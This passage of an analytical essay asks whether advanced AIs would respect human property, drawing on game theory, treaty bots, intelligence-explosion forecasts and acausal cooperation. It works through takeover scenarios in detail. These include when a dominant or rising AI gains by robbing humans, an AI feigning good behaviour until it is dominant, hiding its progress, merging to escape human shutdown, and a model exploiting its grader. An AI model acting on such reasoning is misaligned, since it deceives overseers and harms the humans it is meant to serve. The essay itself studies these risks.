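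Even if AIs could read each other's minds perfectly, they would still face the commitment problem, as the gunslingers do despite knowing each other's motives. An AI might sincerely intend to keep a deal today and change its mind after an upgrade made it profitable to break it. Its partner would have to establish that it would keep its word even then. Inspection would also reveal an AI's weaknesses to its partner, a danger Japan's generals would have recognised. Cryptographic methods can let several parties compute an answer from their secrets without revealing them, but they suit exact questions, such as who has the highest salary, better than the question of whether someone will cheat.

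### Becoming easier to read

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if AIs can't read one another as they are, they could redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They admit that this might be a lot of trouble but think the benefits could be enormous, since parties that can guarantee their promises can make many deals that others can't.

An AI that redesigned itself to gain its partners' trust would have to make sure that the new version wanted the same things as the old one, which is the alignment problem that human developers have with AIs now. The new version would also have to be about as capable, or the AI would fall behind its rivals. And its partners would want to know that no copy of the old version was still running.

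*Split Personality Training* (2026) tests a modest form of legibility by adding a second, honest persona to a model. After the model answers, this persona takes over, with access to the same internal states, and reports what the model was doing. It detected that one model was exploiting flaws in its grading system, which the same model never detected when asked to review itself. A coalition partner would still need to know who had trained the persona, since a dishonest AI could train one to give reassuring reports.

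New models are in some ways becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops. But developers choose designs mainly for their capabilities, whereas AIs that stood to gain a great deal from being trusted might accept a slower design that others could check.

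### Building an enforcer together

The main obstacle to trust within a coalition of AIs is that nobody enforces its agreements, but AIs might be able to build something that would. Assadi calls this a treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Unlike mind reading, a treaty bot could solve the commitment problem, because it would hold the parties to their promises even if they no longer wanted to keep them.

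A treaty bot would need enough power to enforce the treaty. Suppose three AIs hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the world's military power, and each hands the same fraction of its power to the bot. The hardest case is when the two strongest attack the third. The bot and the victim together can match the attackers only if each AI has handed over at least a third of its power. At exactly a third, each side has 50 percent of the total.

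Assadi's main worry is that one party might secretly build in a weakness or a back door. The temptation would be huge in this example, because the strongest AI has about 27 percent of all power after the handover and the bot has 33 percent. If the strongest AI secretly controlled the bot, it would have 60 percent and could rob everyone else. The others would therefore have to be very sure of their inspection before giving up anything, and Haiku often failed at inspecting a new AI for hidden flaws. But a bot that the inspectors helped to design should be easier to check than an unfamiliar one, especially if they keep its task simple.

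The parties also have to agree on what the bot will enforce. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bargaining between several advanced AIs could fail catastrophically even if each were aligned with its developers. It proposes that developers solve this in advance, for example by building compatible systems. That might prevent wars between AIs, but it would also make it easier for them to agree to rob humans.

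### One successor for several AIs

Two AIs could replace themselves with a single AI that pursues both their goals. The LessWrong post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* raises this possibility as an objection to Hanson's hope that AIs and humans would share one law. If AIs can merge, the post argues, they will have no reason to use law among themselves, so preserving human institutions for their sake would probably be futile.

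The post adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. If merging makes AIs more competitive, the AIs that humans can still control would be at a disadvantage.

Combining goals is harder than it sounds. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and the paperclip AI is somewhat stronger. They might build a successor that gets 0.6 points for each paperclip and 0.4 for each staple. If a paperclip and a staple take the same amount of steel, the successor will make only paperclips, and the staple AI will get nothing. They would do better to have the successor spend 60 percent of the steel on paperclips and 40 percent on staples.

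Today's models also don't contain a list of goals that someone could copy out and combine. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that neither AIs nor human brains keep their values in a separate file. He says engineers can average the weights of two models of the same size, but he sees little use for it. Two AIs could instead train a successor on material they both approved, but each would then have to check that the training produced the agreed goals.

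The two AIs would also have to hand over their resources to their successor without either going first. They could do this in many small, matched steps, so that neither gained much by stopping. Once the transfer was complete, they would no longer exist as separate parties and could not rob each other. The precedent set by taking from humans would then give them no reason to fear each other, but the successor might still fear AIs that had not joined.

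### Why humans might have no say

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not take part in agreements of this kind. If an AI offered to build a jointly trusted AI with humans, people would probably be unable to design a trustworthy one themselves, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. Some minds may be able to reject every swindler, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that human minds can.

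People could ask another AI to check the design, as *AuditBench* used Haiku to investigate other models. They would then have to trust the checker, which might have its own reasons to approve a design that cheated them. This would be less of a problem if they had several checkers with conflicting interests and could reward whichever found a flaw. But the checkers might gain more by making a deal with one another.

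Humans could benefit from a treaty without understanding it, as a child can benefit from a trust fund. Two AIs could instruct their bot to protect human property too. But humans would have no way to notice if the AIs left this out, and they could insist on it only while AIs still needed their consent for something. That is also when human inspectors would have the best chance of understanding the AIs' systems.

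The same lack of skill would exclude some AIs. Assadi notes that less sophisticated parties in general might be unable to design or inspect a treaty bot. An older or smaller AI might therefore be left out of the agreement with the humans, even if the stronger AIs had promised to include it.

### If the weaker AIs go on strike

In the AXRP interview, Filan and Assadi discuss a world in which a group of the best possible AIs does 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent, and humans do none. The leading AIs will never become obsolete, and they are strong enough to kill everyone else. Assadi thinks they might still leave humans alone, because the weaker AIs would see humans robbed, fear they were next, and go on strike or demand higher wages.

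Suppose the weaker AIs' work is worth 40 a year to the leaders, who pay 30 for it. The leaders gain 10 a year, so a permanent strike would cost them 10 / 0.05 = 200 at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the weaker AIs only demanded a tenth more pay to make up for the danger, the leaders would lose 3 a year, which has a present value of 60. The leaders would rob the humans only if they expected to gain more than they would lose from the weaker AIs' response.

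Filan objected that the leading AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. The other forty-nine states could not do the same in Alaska, because people cannot copy themselves. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to ruin than land, so weaker AIs that expected an attack might destroy their own data centre, leaving nothing to steal.

Filan expected owners to protect computers better as the computers became more valuable. Assadi thought the reverse had happened so far, since early computers sat in locked rooms and he has often dropped his laptop. Filan doubted that a model like Claude could destroy itself, but Assadi pointed out that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to learn how. They did not settle the question. Fearon offers a reason to take the threat of self-destruction seriously, because small nations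 sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to become known as hard to subjugate.

Assadi also argued that leaders might be badly suited to the weaker AIs' work. A very large model would be a poor choice for a simple, repetitive job, so after killing the small models the leaders would have to build more of them. The table shows what the leaders could earn each year from the captured computers, ignoring the cost of the attack. For comparison, they earn 10 by employing the weaker AIs.

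| How well the copies do the work | Computers that survive | Leaders' yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| As well as the weaker AIs | All | 40 |
| As well as the weaker AIs | Half | 20 |
| Half as well | Half | 10 |
| Half as well | One in ten | 2 |

When the income is well above 10, the threat of a strike wouldn't deter the leaders, because they would gain by replacing the weaker AIs even if nobody had robbed the humans. When it is below 10, a strike would hurt the leaders, who need the weaker AIs. Assadi's point about small models helps only if new small models would also want wages. If the leaders could build ones that worked unpaid and never went on strike, they could keep the whole 40.

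The leaders might prevent a strike by promising the weaker AIs safety. But a treaty bot would not reassure AIs that could not inspect it, so the leaders would have to offer something easier to check. Fearon describes how European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which made the rivals less likely to attack. The leaders could similarly give the weaker AIs part of the humans' property.

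Suppose the humans own 150. If the leaders took all of it and caused a permanent strike, they would lose 50 overall. If they gave half to the weaker AIs and nobody went on strike, each group would gain 75. If the weaker AIs owned 400 in total, the earlier formula for precedent gives a limit of 0.05 × 75 / 400, or about 0.9 percent a year. They should refuse their half and threaten to strike if they think robbing the humans would add more than this to their own yearly risk of losing everything.

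## What remains if one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined?

Precedent and reputation both depend on what other agents would do after a robbery. If one AI became stronger than everyone else combined, the others could still learn from its example that robbery is acceptable, but they could only rob one another. They could refuse to sell the AI anything, but it could take what it wanted. Because it would have nothing to fear from anyone, it would profit from taking human property even if the property was worth very little.

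Proponents concede that reputation and precedent would not restrain an AI stronger than everyone else combined. Grace wrote that a party with that much power need not worry about the law, because it already has its majority. Assadi writes that if only one agent matters, "there are no coordination problems", and he thinks property exists to solve such problems. An AI that could kill all humans unaided and build its own nanotechnology in three days would have no selfish reason to leave them anything.

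That example combines overwhelming force with complete self-sufficiency. An AI with only the force would still want things that others make. In the earlier example of a strike, the leading AIs were strong enough to kill everyone, but a permanent strike by the weaker AIs would still have left them 200 worse off. So a dominant AI still has some reputational reason to respect human property until it can run the economy with its own copies. It loses the precedent reason sooner, because overwhelming force is enough to remove it.

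### Stronger but not yet safe

An AI with slightly more than half of all power has little reason to feel secure, because the stronger side sometimes loses. In the earlier formula for uncertain fights, α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. The table shows how often everyone else, acting together, would defeat the AI.

| AI's share of all power | Others win if α = 2 | Others win if α = 6 |
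|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 31% | 8% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | Almost never |

Suppose an AI owns 100 and has three quarters of all power, α is 2, and robbing humans would certainly unite everyone else against it. It would have a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so it should hold back unless it would gain more than about 11. This protection depends on the others uniting, and many of them might prefer to stay out of a fight they would probably lose.

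### An AI that expects to win soon

An AI that expects to become dominant has less to lose from a boycott, because the boycott will stop mattering once the AI is strong enough. In the earlier trade example, the AI could gain 10 at once by taking human property, its trade with other AIs was worth 2 a year, and its discount rate was 5 percent. It was better off leaving humans alone if taking their property would permanently end more than a quarter of that trade.

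If the AI expects to be dominant in three years, it can lose only three years of trade. Even if every partner leaves, the loss is worth

2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + 2/1.05³ ≈ 5.4.

This is less than 10, so the AI does better by taking the property than by leaving it alone forever. The table shows how much of its trade the AI would have to lose to be deterred.

| Years until dominance | Share of trade that must disappear |
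|---|---|
| 3 | No share is enough |
| 6 | 99% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 40% |
| Never | 25% |

But these figures compare taking the property now with never taking it, and an AI that expects dominance could also wait. It could behave well for three years, keep trade worth 5.4, and then take the property once nobody could stop it. A gain of 10 in three years is worth 8.6 today, so waiting yields about 14, compared with 10 for taking the property now and losing all trade. Taking it now beats waiting only if less than a quarter of the trade would disappear, which is the same limit as for an AI that will never be dominant. In this model, reputation can therefore only delay the robbery. During those three years, humans could not tell this AI from one that would always respect their property.

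The same is true of precedent. An AI that had 100 and could gain 2 by robbing humans was willing to do so only if it added less than 0.1 percent a year to its risk of losing everything. If the AI would become dominant in three years and the added risk would then end, it would accept up to about 0.7 percent a year. However, if it lost everything before then, it would also lose its chance of dominance. If it expected to control 10,000 in three years, it would rather wait than accept even 0.01 percent a year.

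This calculation leaves out what the AI could lose by waiting. A rival might take the property first, or humans might sell it. The property might also be what makes the AI dominant. If seizing human data centres would bring dominance in one year instead of three, the AI would lose at most 1.9 in trade and gain two extra years of supremacy.

### When the others can see it coming

So far the AI's partners have reacted only to what it does. If they also knew when it would become dominant, they would have reason to withdraw before it robbed anyone.

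As with the chain store, cooperation can unravel from the last round back to the first when everyone knows which round is the last. If the players don't know, the unraveling has no known last round to start from. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, assuming the other player never cooperates again. If there is always a 50 percent chance of another round, a player can expect one more round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. If the chance is higher, the expected loss is larger than the gain, and the player does better by cooperating.

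If everybody knew that an AI would become dominant in exactly three years, its partners would leave nothing with it in the third year that it could keep. The AI would then have no reason to protect their trust in the second year, so they would withdraw their deposits that year too, and so on back to the present. Partners who thought the AI might be honest because of its training could stay longer, as in the chain-store model. Any others would trade only for payment on delivery.

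Uncertainty about the date would help only if dominance was unlikely in any given year. In the earlier example, a partner that kept assets worth 50 with the AI and gained 1 a year by doing so would leave if it thought the yearly risk of losing them was above 2 percent. If the AI would certainly take the assets on becoming dominant, a 3 percent yearly chance of dominance would drive this partner away, however well the AI behaved. The AI would then have no trust left to lose by robbing humans. Partners that gained 5 a year on the same assets would stay until the chance reached 10 percent, so an AI would have more reason to behave if its partners gained a lot from trusting it.

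Outsiders would probably be uncertain about when one AI would become stronger than everyone else combined. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. This uncertainty could prolong trust in an AI whether it would never abuse that trust or was about to.

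### Promises that a rising AI can't make

An AI that saw its rivals growing nervous might promise to respect everyone's property, including humans', once it was dominant. But nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Powell (2006) traced several familiar explanations of war to large, rapid shifts in power that cause this problem.

Suppose all the world's property is worth 1,000 and earns 50 a year. If the other AIs and humans attacked the rising AI today, they would have a 70 percent chance of winning, and the fight would cost them 150. An attack is therefore worth 700 − 150 = 550 to them now, but it will be worth nothing once the AI is dominant.

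The rising AI could try to buy peace by handing over the whole 50 every year. The others would accept this year's payment only if an attack next year would still be worth at least 525, since 50 + 525/1.05 = 550, the value of attacking now. Their chance of winning could therefore fall from 70 percent to no lower than 67.5 percent in the first year. Repeating the calculation for each later year shows that the AI could keep the peace throughout its rise only if the rise took at least about 15 years. If it expected to become dominant in three years, it couldn't pay the others enough, and they would do better to attack now.

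If others went to war to stop one AI from becoming dominant, they would be fighting for themselves, and human property could be destroyed. The threat of an early attack might still protect humans for a while, because an AI that wanted to look harmless would avoid robbing anyone. But the AI could also respond by hiding its progress or striking first.

The rising AI could make its promises credible by redesigning itself to keep them, if others could verify the change. A treaty bot could enforce those promises only if it were strong enough to restrain the AI after its rise, in which case the AI would not be dominant.

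### Could software run away?

If no AI is likely to become dominant, these problems matter much less. Assadi thinks the main danger is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more computer chips. He estimates the chance of one at 5 to 10 percent.

He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. Davidson and Eth call this r, but here it is R because r already stands for the discount rate. Once AIs do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Progress speeds up if research grows faster than good ideas become harder to find. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that research effort always grows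 in step with efficiency.

| R | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress fizzles out when R is below 1 and explodes when R is above 1. Taken literally, R = 2 would mean infinitely many doublings within three and a half years, so some physical limit would have to slow progress before then.

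Assadi considers the estimates of R extremely noisy. He trusts the estimate for the chess program Stockfish most, because it uses a continuous record of accepted changes to the code. That estimate is also the lowest. Other estimates rely on rough measures of effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. Where other fields have reliable measurements, as with soybean yields, estimates are typically below 1, though those for computer chips are between 2.5 and 5. He concludes that R for recent AI research is about as likely to be above 1 as below.

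He then lowers the odds because recent progress also relied on more chips and more data. In a software explosion, there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data, which could teach them more about chess but not about geography.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also describes the evidence as weak and attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. A follow-up to Davidson and Eth's work, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, roughly estimates a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These odds assume that AI has already taken over AI research, so they don't contradict Assadi's lower figure.

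### New evidence from inside a laboratory

Ten months after Assadi last edited his essay, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks help from AI accounts for much of the speed-up.

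The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

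According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence. Rivals worried about one AI's rise would face the same problem, since the facts that could reassure or alarm them are the ones its developer most wants to hide.

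Other researchers had already seen faster progress but explained it differently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, whose abilities have grown two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new technique can cause a burst of progress without any feedback loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR also thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

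Davidson himself separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. In his judgement, they are strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then explode. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps:

1. Better models do more research work. This step now looks much stronger to him than before.
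2. More research work adds to the total research effort, unless a shortage of chips for experiments holds it back. Progress has doubled in speed without running into that shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but he thinks the shortage could still arise later.
3. More research effort produces better models. Part of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, which makes this step look somewhat stronger too.

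METR's findings weaken Assadi's argument about chips but don't refute it. A speed-up of this size suggests that extra AI research can be useful even when chips don't multiply as quickly. But Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it stops growing, as it would in the explosion Assadi has in mind.

Others expect things to move much faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration, if it compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar extrapolation but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. One doubling of speed doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, because the next doubling could take more time or less. Still, the evidence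 from 2026 makes a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software explosion look low, though nobody can say with confidence what the right figure is.

### From a fast lead to dominance

A software explosion would not make one AI dominant if several developers went through it together, but it would increase the leader's advantage over its rivals, even if they never fell further behind on the calendar. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If everyone speeds up so that three years of progress take one, that lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. If ten years of progress take one, it equals more than three years.

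An AI's share of the world's chips would limit its advantage. An AI running on 15 percent of them would need software about 5.7 times as efficient as everyone else's (0.85 ÷ 0.15) to do more thinking than all of them combined. That is about two and a half more doublings of efficiency than its rivals had achieved. It would also need factories, energy and weapons, which better software can't supply immediately, although an AI that could hack its rivals' machines might not have to build its own.

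In the AXRP interview, Filan asked whether one AI that pulled ahead slowly would be as dangerous as twenty that rose quickly together. Assadi thought both cases would be worse than many AIs rising gradually, but not as bad as a single AI rising fast. He had no strong view about which of Filan's two cases was worse.

### How much property rights for AIs would help

Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks a big part of the remaining risk is that one AI might rapidly go from modest abilities to godlike ones. These figures leave out milder expropriations. He expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of humans and AIs, and some people to lose property in them.

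His estimates depend heavily on the chance that one AI becomes dominant, because property rights give a dominant AI no reason for restraint. Suppose a dominant AI would bring disaster 80 percent of the time, and that without one the risk would be 1 percent if AIs had property rights and 8 percent if they did not. At a 7.5 percent chance of dominance, these invented figures give totals within the ranges Assadi suggested.

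| Chance that one AI becomes dominant | Total risk with AI property rights | Total risk without them |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 17% | 22% |
| 40% | 33% | 37% |

Property rights halve the risk in the first row but remove only about a ninth of it in the last. Assadi said any solution to a rapid rise by a single AI would have to be separate from his proposal, and that there might be little anyone could do. He liked the idea, from earlier AXRP guest Gabriel Weil, of making companies pay punitive damages if they come close to causing an intelligence explosion.

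## Could a dominant AI still answer to someone stronger?

An AI that had overpowered everyone on Earth might still face something stronger. It could build a successor more capable than itself, encounter an older civilisation in space, or turn out to be living in someone else's simulation. The mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" for beings with both superiors and inferiors. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought the idea wonderful, but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it and that its game-theoretic payoff was hard to articulate.

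The reward for sparing humans would have to come from someone stronger than the AI. Suppose an AI owns property worth 100, and there is a chance s that a stronger party will one day be able to take all of it. Let d be how much sparing humans raises the chance that the stronger party spares the AI. If the AI is risk-neutral and perfectly patient, it should leave human property alone when taking it would gain the AI less than 100 · s · d.

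| Chance of meeting someone stronger | d = 50 points | d = 10 points | d = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If humans own 2, the AI should spare them in only three of these nine cases. The AI could hardly be sure that nobody anywhere was stronger, so s might be fairly high. It is harder to estimate d, because a stronger party might not know how the AI had treated humans, or might not care.

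### Successors it builds itself

The AIs in Assadi's argument fear successors that other developers will build. A dominant AI would decide for itself whether to have a successor and what goals to give it. If it could pass on its own goals, it would lose nothing by being replaced. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips would hand its factories to a successor that wanted paperclips just as much and made them faster. A dominant AI that couldn't be sure of passing on its goals could decline to build a successor.

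The remaining case is an AI that builds a successor it can't control, perhaps by mistake. The AI's treatment of humans might matter if the successor learned how to behave partly from its maker's history, much as today's models learn from human writing. But the AI would choose the training material, and it would lose far less by editing a few records than by giving up property, so d is probably close to zero for successors.

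### An older brother

A dominant AI would have no such control over aliens. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), a newly built superintelligence reasons that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that any older one would have an unbeatable lead and would probably destroy it. So it simulates the oldest superintelligence and tries to negotiate its own surrender.

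The imagined Older Brother says that he is frightened too, because when he woke up he couldn't know he was the first. If two civilisations are a thousand light years apart and one builds a superintelligence, the other may have built its own centuries earlier, and the news would not have arrived yet. He argues that both AIs do well to adopt the same policy, under which the stronger protects the weaker's values as long as that isn't too inconvenient. Each then has near-certain survival instead of an even chance of annihilation.

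Older Brother also wants protection for AIs that don't exist yet. He will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared the biological civilisation that was going to create him. The younger AI agrees to leave every such civilisation alone and to hide its own engineering from them. In the story, this is why humans have never seen any aliens.

In comments under the story, one reader objected that a risk-neutral AI would not want the bargain, because it would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of a whole universe of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe. Another doubted the threat, because an AI that had conquered many young civilisations might have more resources than the one that came to punish it. A third thought that the weaker side's share would depend on how much it could destroy. If it could destroy nearly everything the stronger side owned, it might get half, but if it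 couldn't destroy even its own star systems in time, it would get nothing.

Aliens might also be so far away that they would take centuries to arrive, and only an extremely patient AI would worry about them. At an annual discount rate of 5 percent, a loss of 100 in 200 years counts for less than 0.01 today, compared with about 82 at a rate of 0.1 percent.

Even if the bargain works, it doesn't cover humans who have already built a dominant AI. It protects young civilisations that may still produce a superintelligence, and it protects the weaker superintelligence, which may then pursue its own values in its own star system. If those values include respect for its makers' property, its makers are safe without the bargain. Humans would count as a young civilisation only if they might build another superintelligence, which a dominant AI would be eager to prevent.

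Aliens who liked people might also offer the AI something in exchange for them. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to keep humans in some form, but it could do that by storing scans of their brains while taking everything they owned.

### Whoever runs the simulation

If a dominant AI lived in a simulated world, whoever ran the simulation could reward the AI or switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats simulators as one possible part of a "cosmic host", the agents whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that such a host probably exists, since there are several ways it could. Simulators might be running our world, a very large universe or multiverse would contain many advanced civilisations, and there might be a god.

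Bostrom thinks the members of this host may have developed norms, as countries have, and that we would have both prudential and moral reasons to follow them. The prudential reason is that the host may affect our interests. It might do this directly, or its treatment of things we care about in its own regions might depend on how it predicts we will act in ours. To explain the moral reason, he compares us to a passenger on a sleeper train whose companions have all asked to keep the window open, and who may have a duty to leave it open even if strong enough to shut it. He expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the norms, and to follow them if that is prudent.

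None of this shows that the norms protect human property. Bostrom mainly advises humans to build an AI that respects the host, and he warns against caring only about human welfare. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy. Eight billion humans might do tolerably well under the first rule but would have almost no influence under the last.

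The cosmic host might even sympathise with an AI that robs humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that the host's members are mostly AIs that escaped their makers' intentions. If such failures usually produced AIs with the same goal, the host might prefer our AI to fail in the same way. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong post, objects that the idea of a cosmic host relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want and whether they would come to think alike.

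The same uncertainty weakens the hope that simulators are testing whether an AI will be kind to the weak. They might instead be testing whether it can run an economy efficiently, in which case evicting unproductive owners could pass the test. They might also be historians who want to see what happens and will reward nobody.

An AI might be able to tell that it wasn't in a simulation with limited computing power. For example, it could solve problems that require an enormous amount of computing and check the answers, which such a simulation couldn't supply. That would rule out tests run by humans, but perhaps not tests run by beings who live under different physical laws and have far more computing power. Bostrom thinks such simulators are possible, and their wishes would be the hardest to guess.

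### Cooperating without contact

A dominant AI might take account of agents it will never meet. Writers call this acausal cooperation, because neither side does anything that affects the other's decision. In the AXRP interview, Filan explained it with two people in different galaxies who can't afford to talk:

1. Each can do something in his own galaxy that the other would value.
2. Each works out that the other exists and roughly how the other thinks.
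3. Each concludes that the other will do his part if and only if he would do his own.
4. Both therefore do their parts, and both are better off.

In the easiest case, each side has a perfect copy of the other's mind. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) points out that neither then needs to trust the other, because each can run the copy and see what the other will do.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that similarity can be enough reason to cooperate. He adapts a game by Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people receive the same letter and can't confer. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others 2 dollars, and anyone who answers D keeps 5 dollars. D pays more whatever the others do. But the letter also says that all twenty think alike about strange problems like this one. If they all answer D, each gets 5 dollars,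 and if they all answer C, each gets 38. Someone who knows that the others will probably answer as he does has a reason to choose C.

Under standard game theory, this reasoning fails because one player's choice can't change what another has already chosen. If a dominant AI took that view, distant agents would give it no reason for restraint. If it accepted the reasoning, the result would depend on how alike the agents were. Suppose two players can each give the other 5 or keep 2, and each is 80 percent likely to make the same choice as the other. A player who gives then has an 80 percent chance of receiving 5, compared with 20 percent for a player who keeps the 2. That difference is worth 3 on average, more than the 2 given up. If the players are only 60 percent likely to match, the difference is worth 1, and each does better to keep the 2.

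Oesterheld also argues that the agents who benefit from your help don't have to be the ones who help you. Suppose ten people stand in a line, and each can either give 5 dollars to the next person or keep 2. Nobody can repay the person who helped him. If none of them knows his place in the line and they all make the same choice, giving earns each person 4.50 dollars on average, since nine of the ten receive 5 dollars, while keeping earns each person 2.

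Civilisations could form a line from strongest to weakest, in which each can spare the next. Oesterheld imagines a leader who discovers a primitive civilisation with very weak defences, and whose advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. If civilisations hide their strength, the leader doesn't know whether a stronger one is making the same decision about his own people. By sparing the weaker civilisation, he gains evidence that a stronger one would spare his. This evidence is what a civilisation gains by following Good's rule, a benefit Vinge found hard to articulate.

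The incentive to spare weaker agents disappears if everyone knows the order of strength. The strongest agent doesn't need anyone's mercy, so it has no reason to show any. The second strongest then can't expect mercy and has no reason to show it either, and so on down the line, as in the chain-store game. Oesterheld thinks agents could avoid this by committing to cooperate before they learned their positions. A dominant AI on Earth would know that it was stronger than humans but not where it ranked in the universe, so it might be uncertain enough for the argument to apply.

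### Beings with any demands you like

Assadi accepts this kind of cooperation between agents that can simulate each other but rejects it between strangers. If it applied to strangers, he argues, he could invent any being, give it any preferences, and be obliged to trade with it. His example is Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures people who didn't help create it. He thinks the basilisk matters only because it shows that the reasoning is absurd.

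Filan replied that some beings are more likely than others. Following Oesterheld, he supposed that perhaps at least 1 percent of intelligent creatures in the universe came from something like biological evolution, which limits what they are like and so lets us reason about them. Some of them would want to cooperate, whereas a desire to spoil others' cooperation would be harder to evolve because it benefits nobody. Assadi answered that such beings might want something opposed to what we were doing and punish us for it. He agreed that some beings are more likely than others but thought evolution was a very weak constraint. Filan said it was at least a tighter constraint than any on gods, whom people can imagine with any wishes.

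Suppose an AI thinks that 3 percent of the stronger beings it might face would treat it better for sparing humans, and that 1 percent would treat it worse, perhaps because they wanted the matter for something else. Then d, the difference between these shares, is 2 percentage points. If both were 3 percent, d would be zero.

Even a tiny d might give the AI enough reason to leave our solar system to humans. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a patient AI that expected to use them all would give up roughly one part in 100 billion by doing so. Under the earlier formula, it should make that sacrifice if s · d is greater than that fraction. But chances this small are hard to estimate, and the AI could not safely ignore equally small chances of beings who wanted the opposite.

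Filan's reply makes it more plausible that some distant beings care about the weak, but it gives less support to the idea that they would care about property rights. Assadi's example of hunter-gatherers suggests that beings could evolve much as we did and feel pity for humans, yet have no objection to an AI taking humans' land.

### Are humans the ones to be spared?

Oesterheld argues that agents can safely exclude anyone, including the weak, who doesn't cooperate in this way at all, because every agent who does will know that the exclusion doesn't threaten it. He warns against excluding anyone else, since an agent that looked for ways to exclude others would have reason to expect the same from them. Very few people have ever based a decision on what similar agents in other galaxies would do, so an AI could exclude most of humanity without weakening the rule that protected it.

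Critics who accept acausal cooperation have made a related objection to the idea that an AI would reward humans for creating it. A shopkeeper who gives credit only to customers she correctly predicts will pay gives them a reason to be the kind of people who pay. If she gives credit to everyone, they have no such reason, because they would get the goods anyway. Humans who build an AI they can't understand are like the shopkeeper who gives credit to everyone. They would have switched the AI on whether or not it was going to respect their property, so being created gives it no reason to do so. If humans could understand AIs well enough to release only the ones that would keep their word, they could probably build one that cared about them in the first place.

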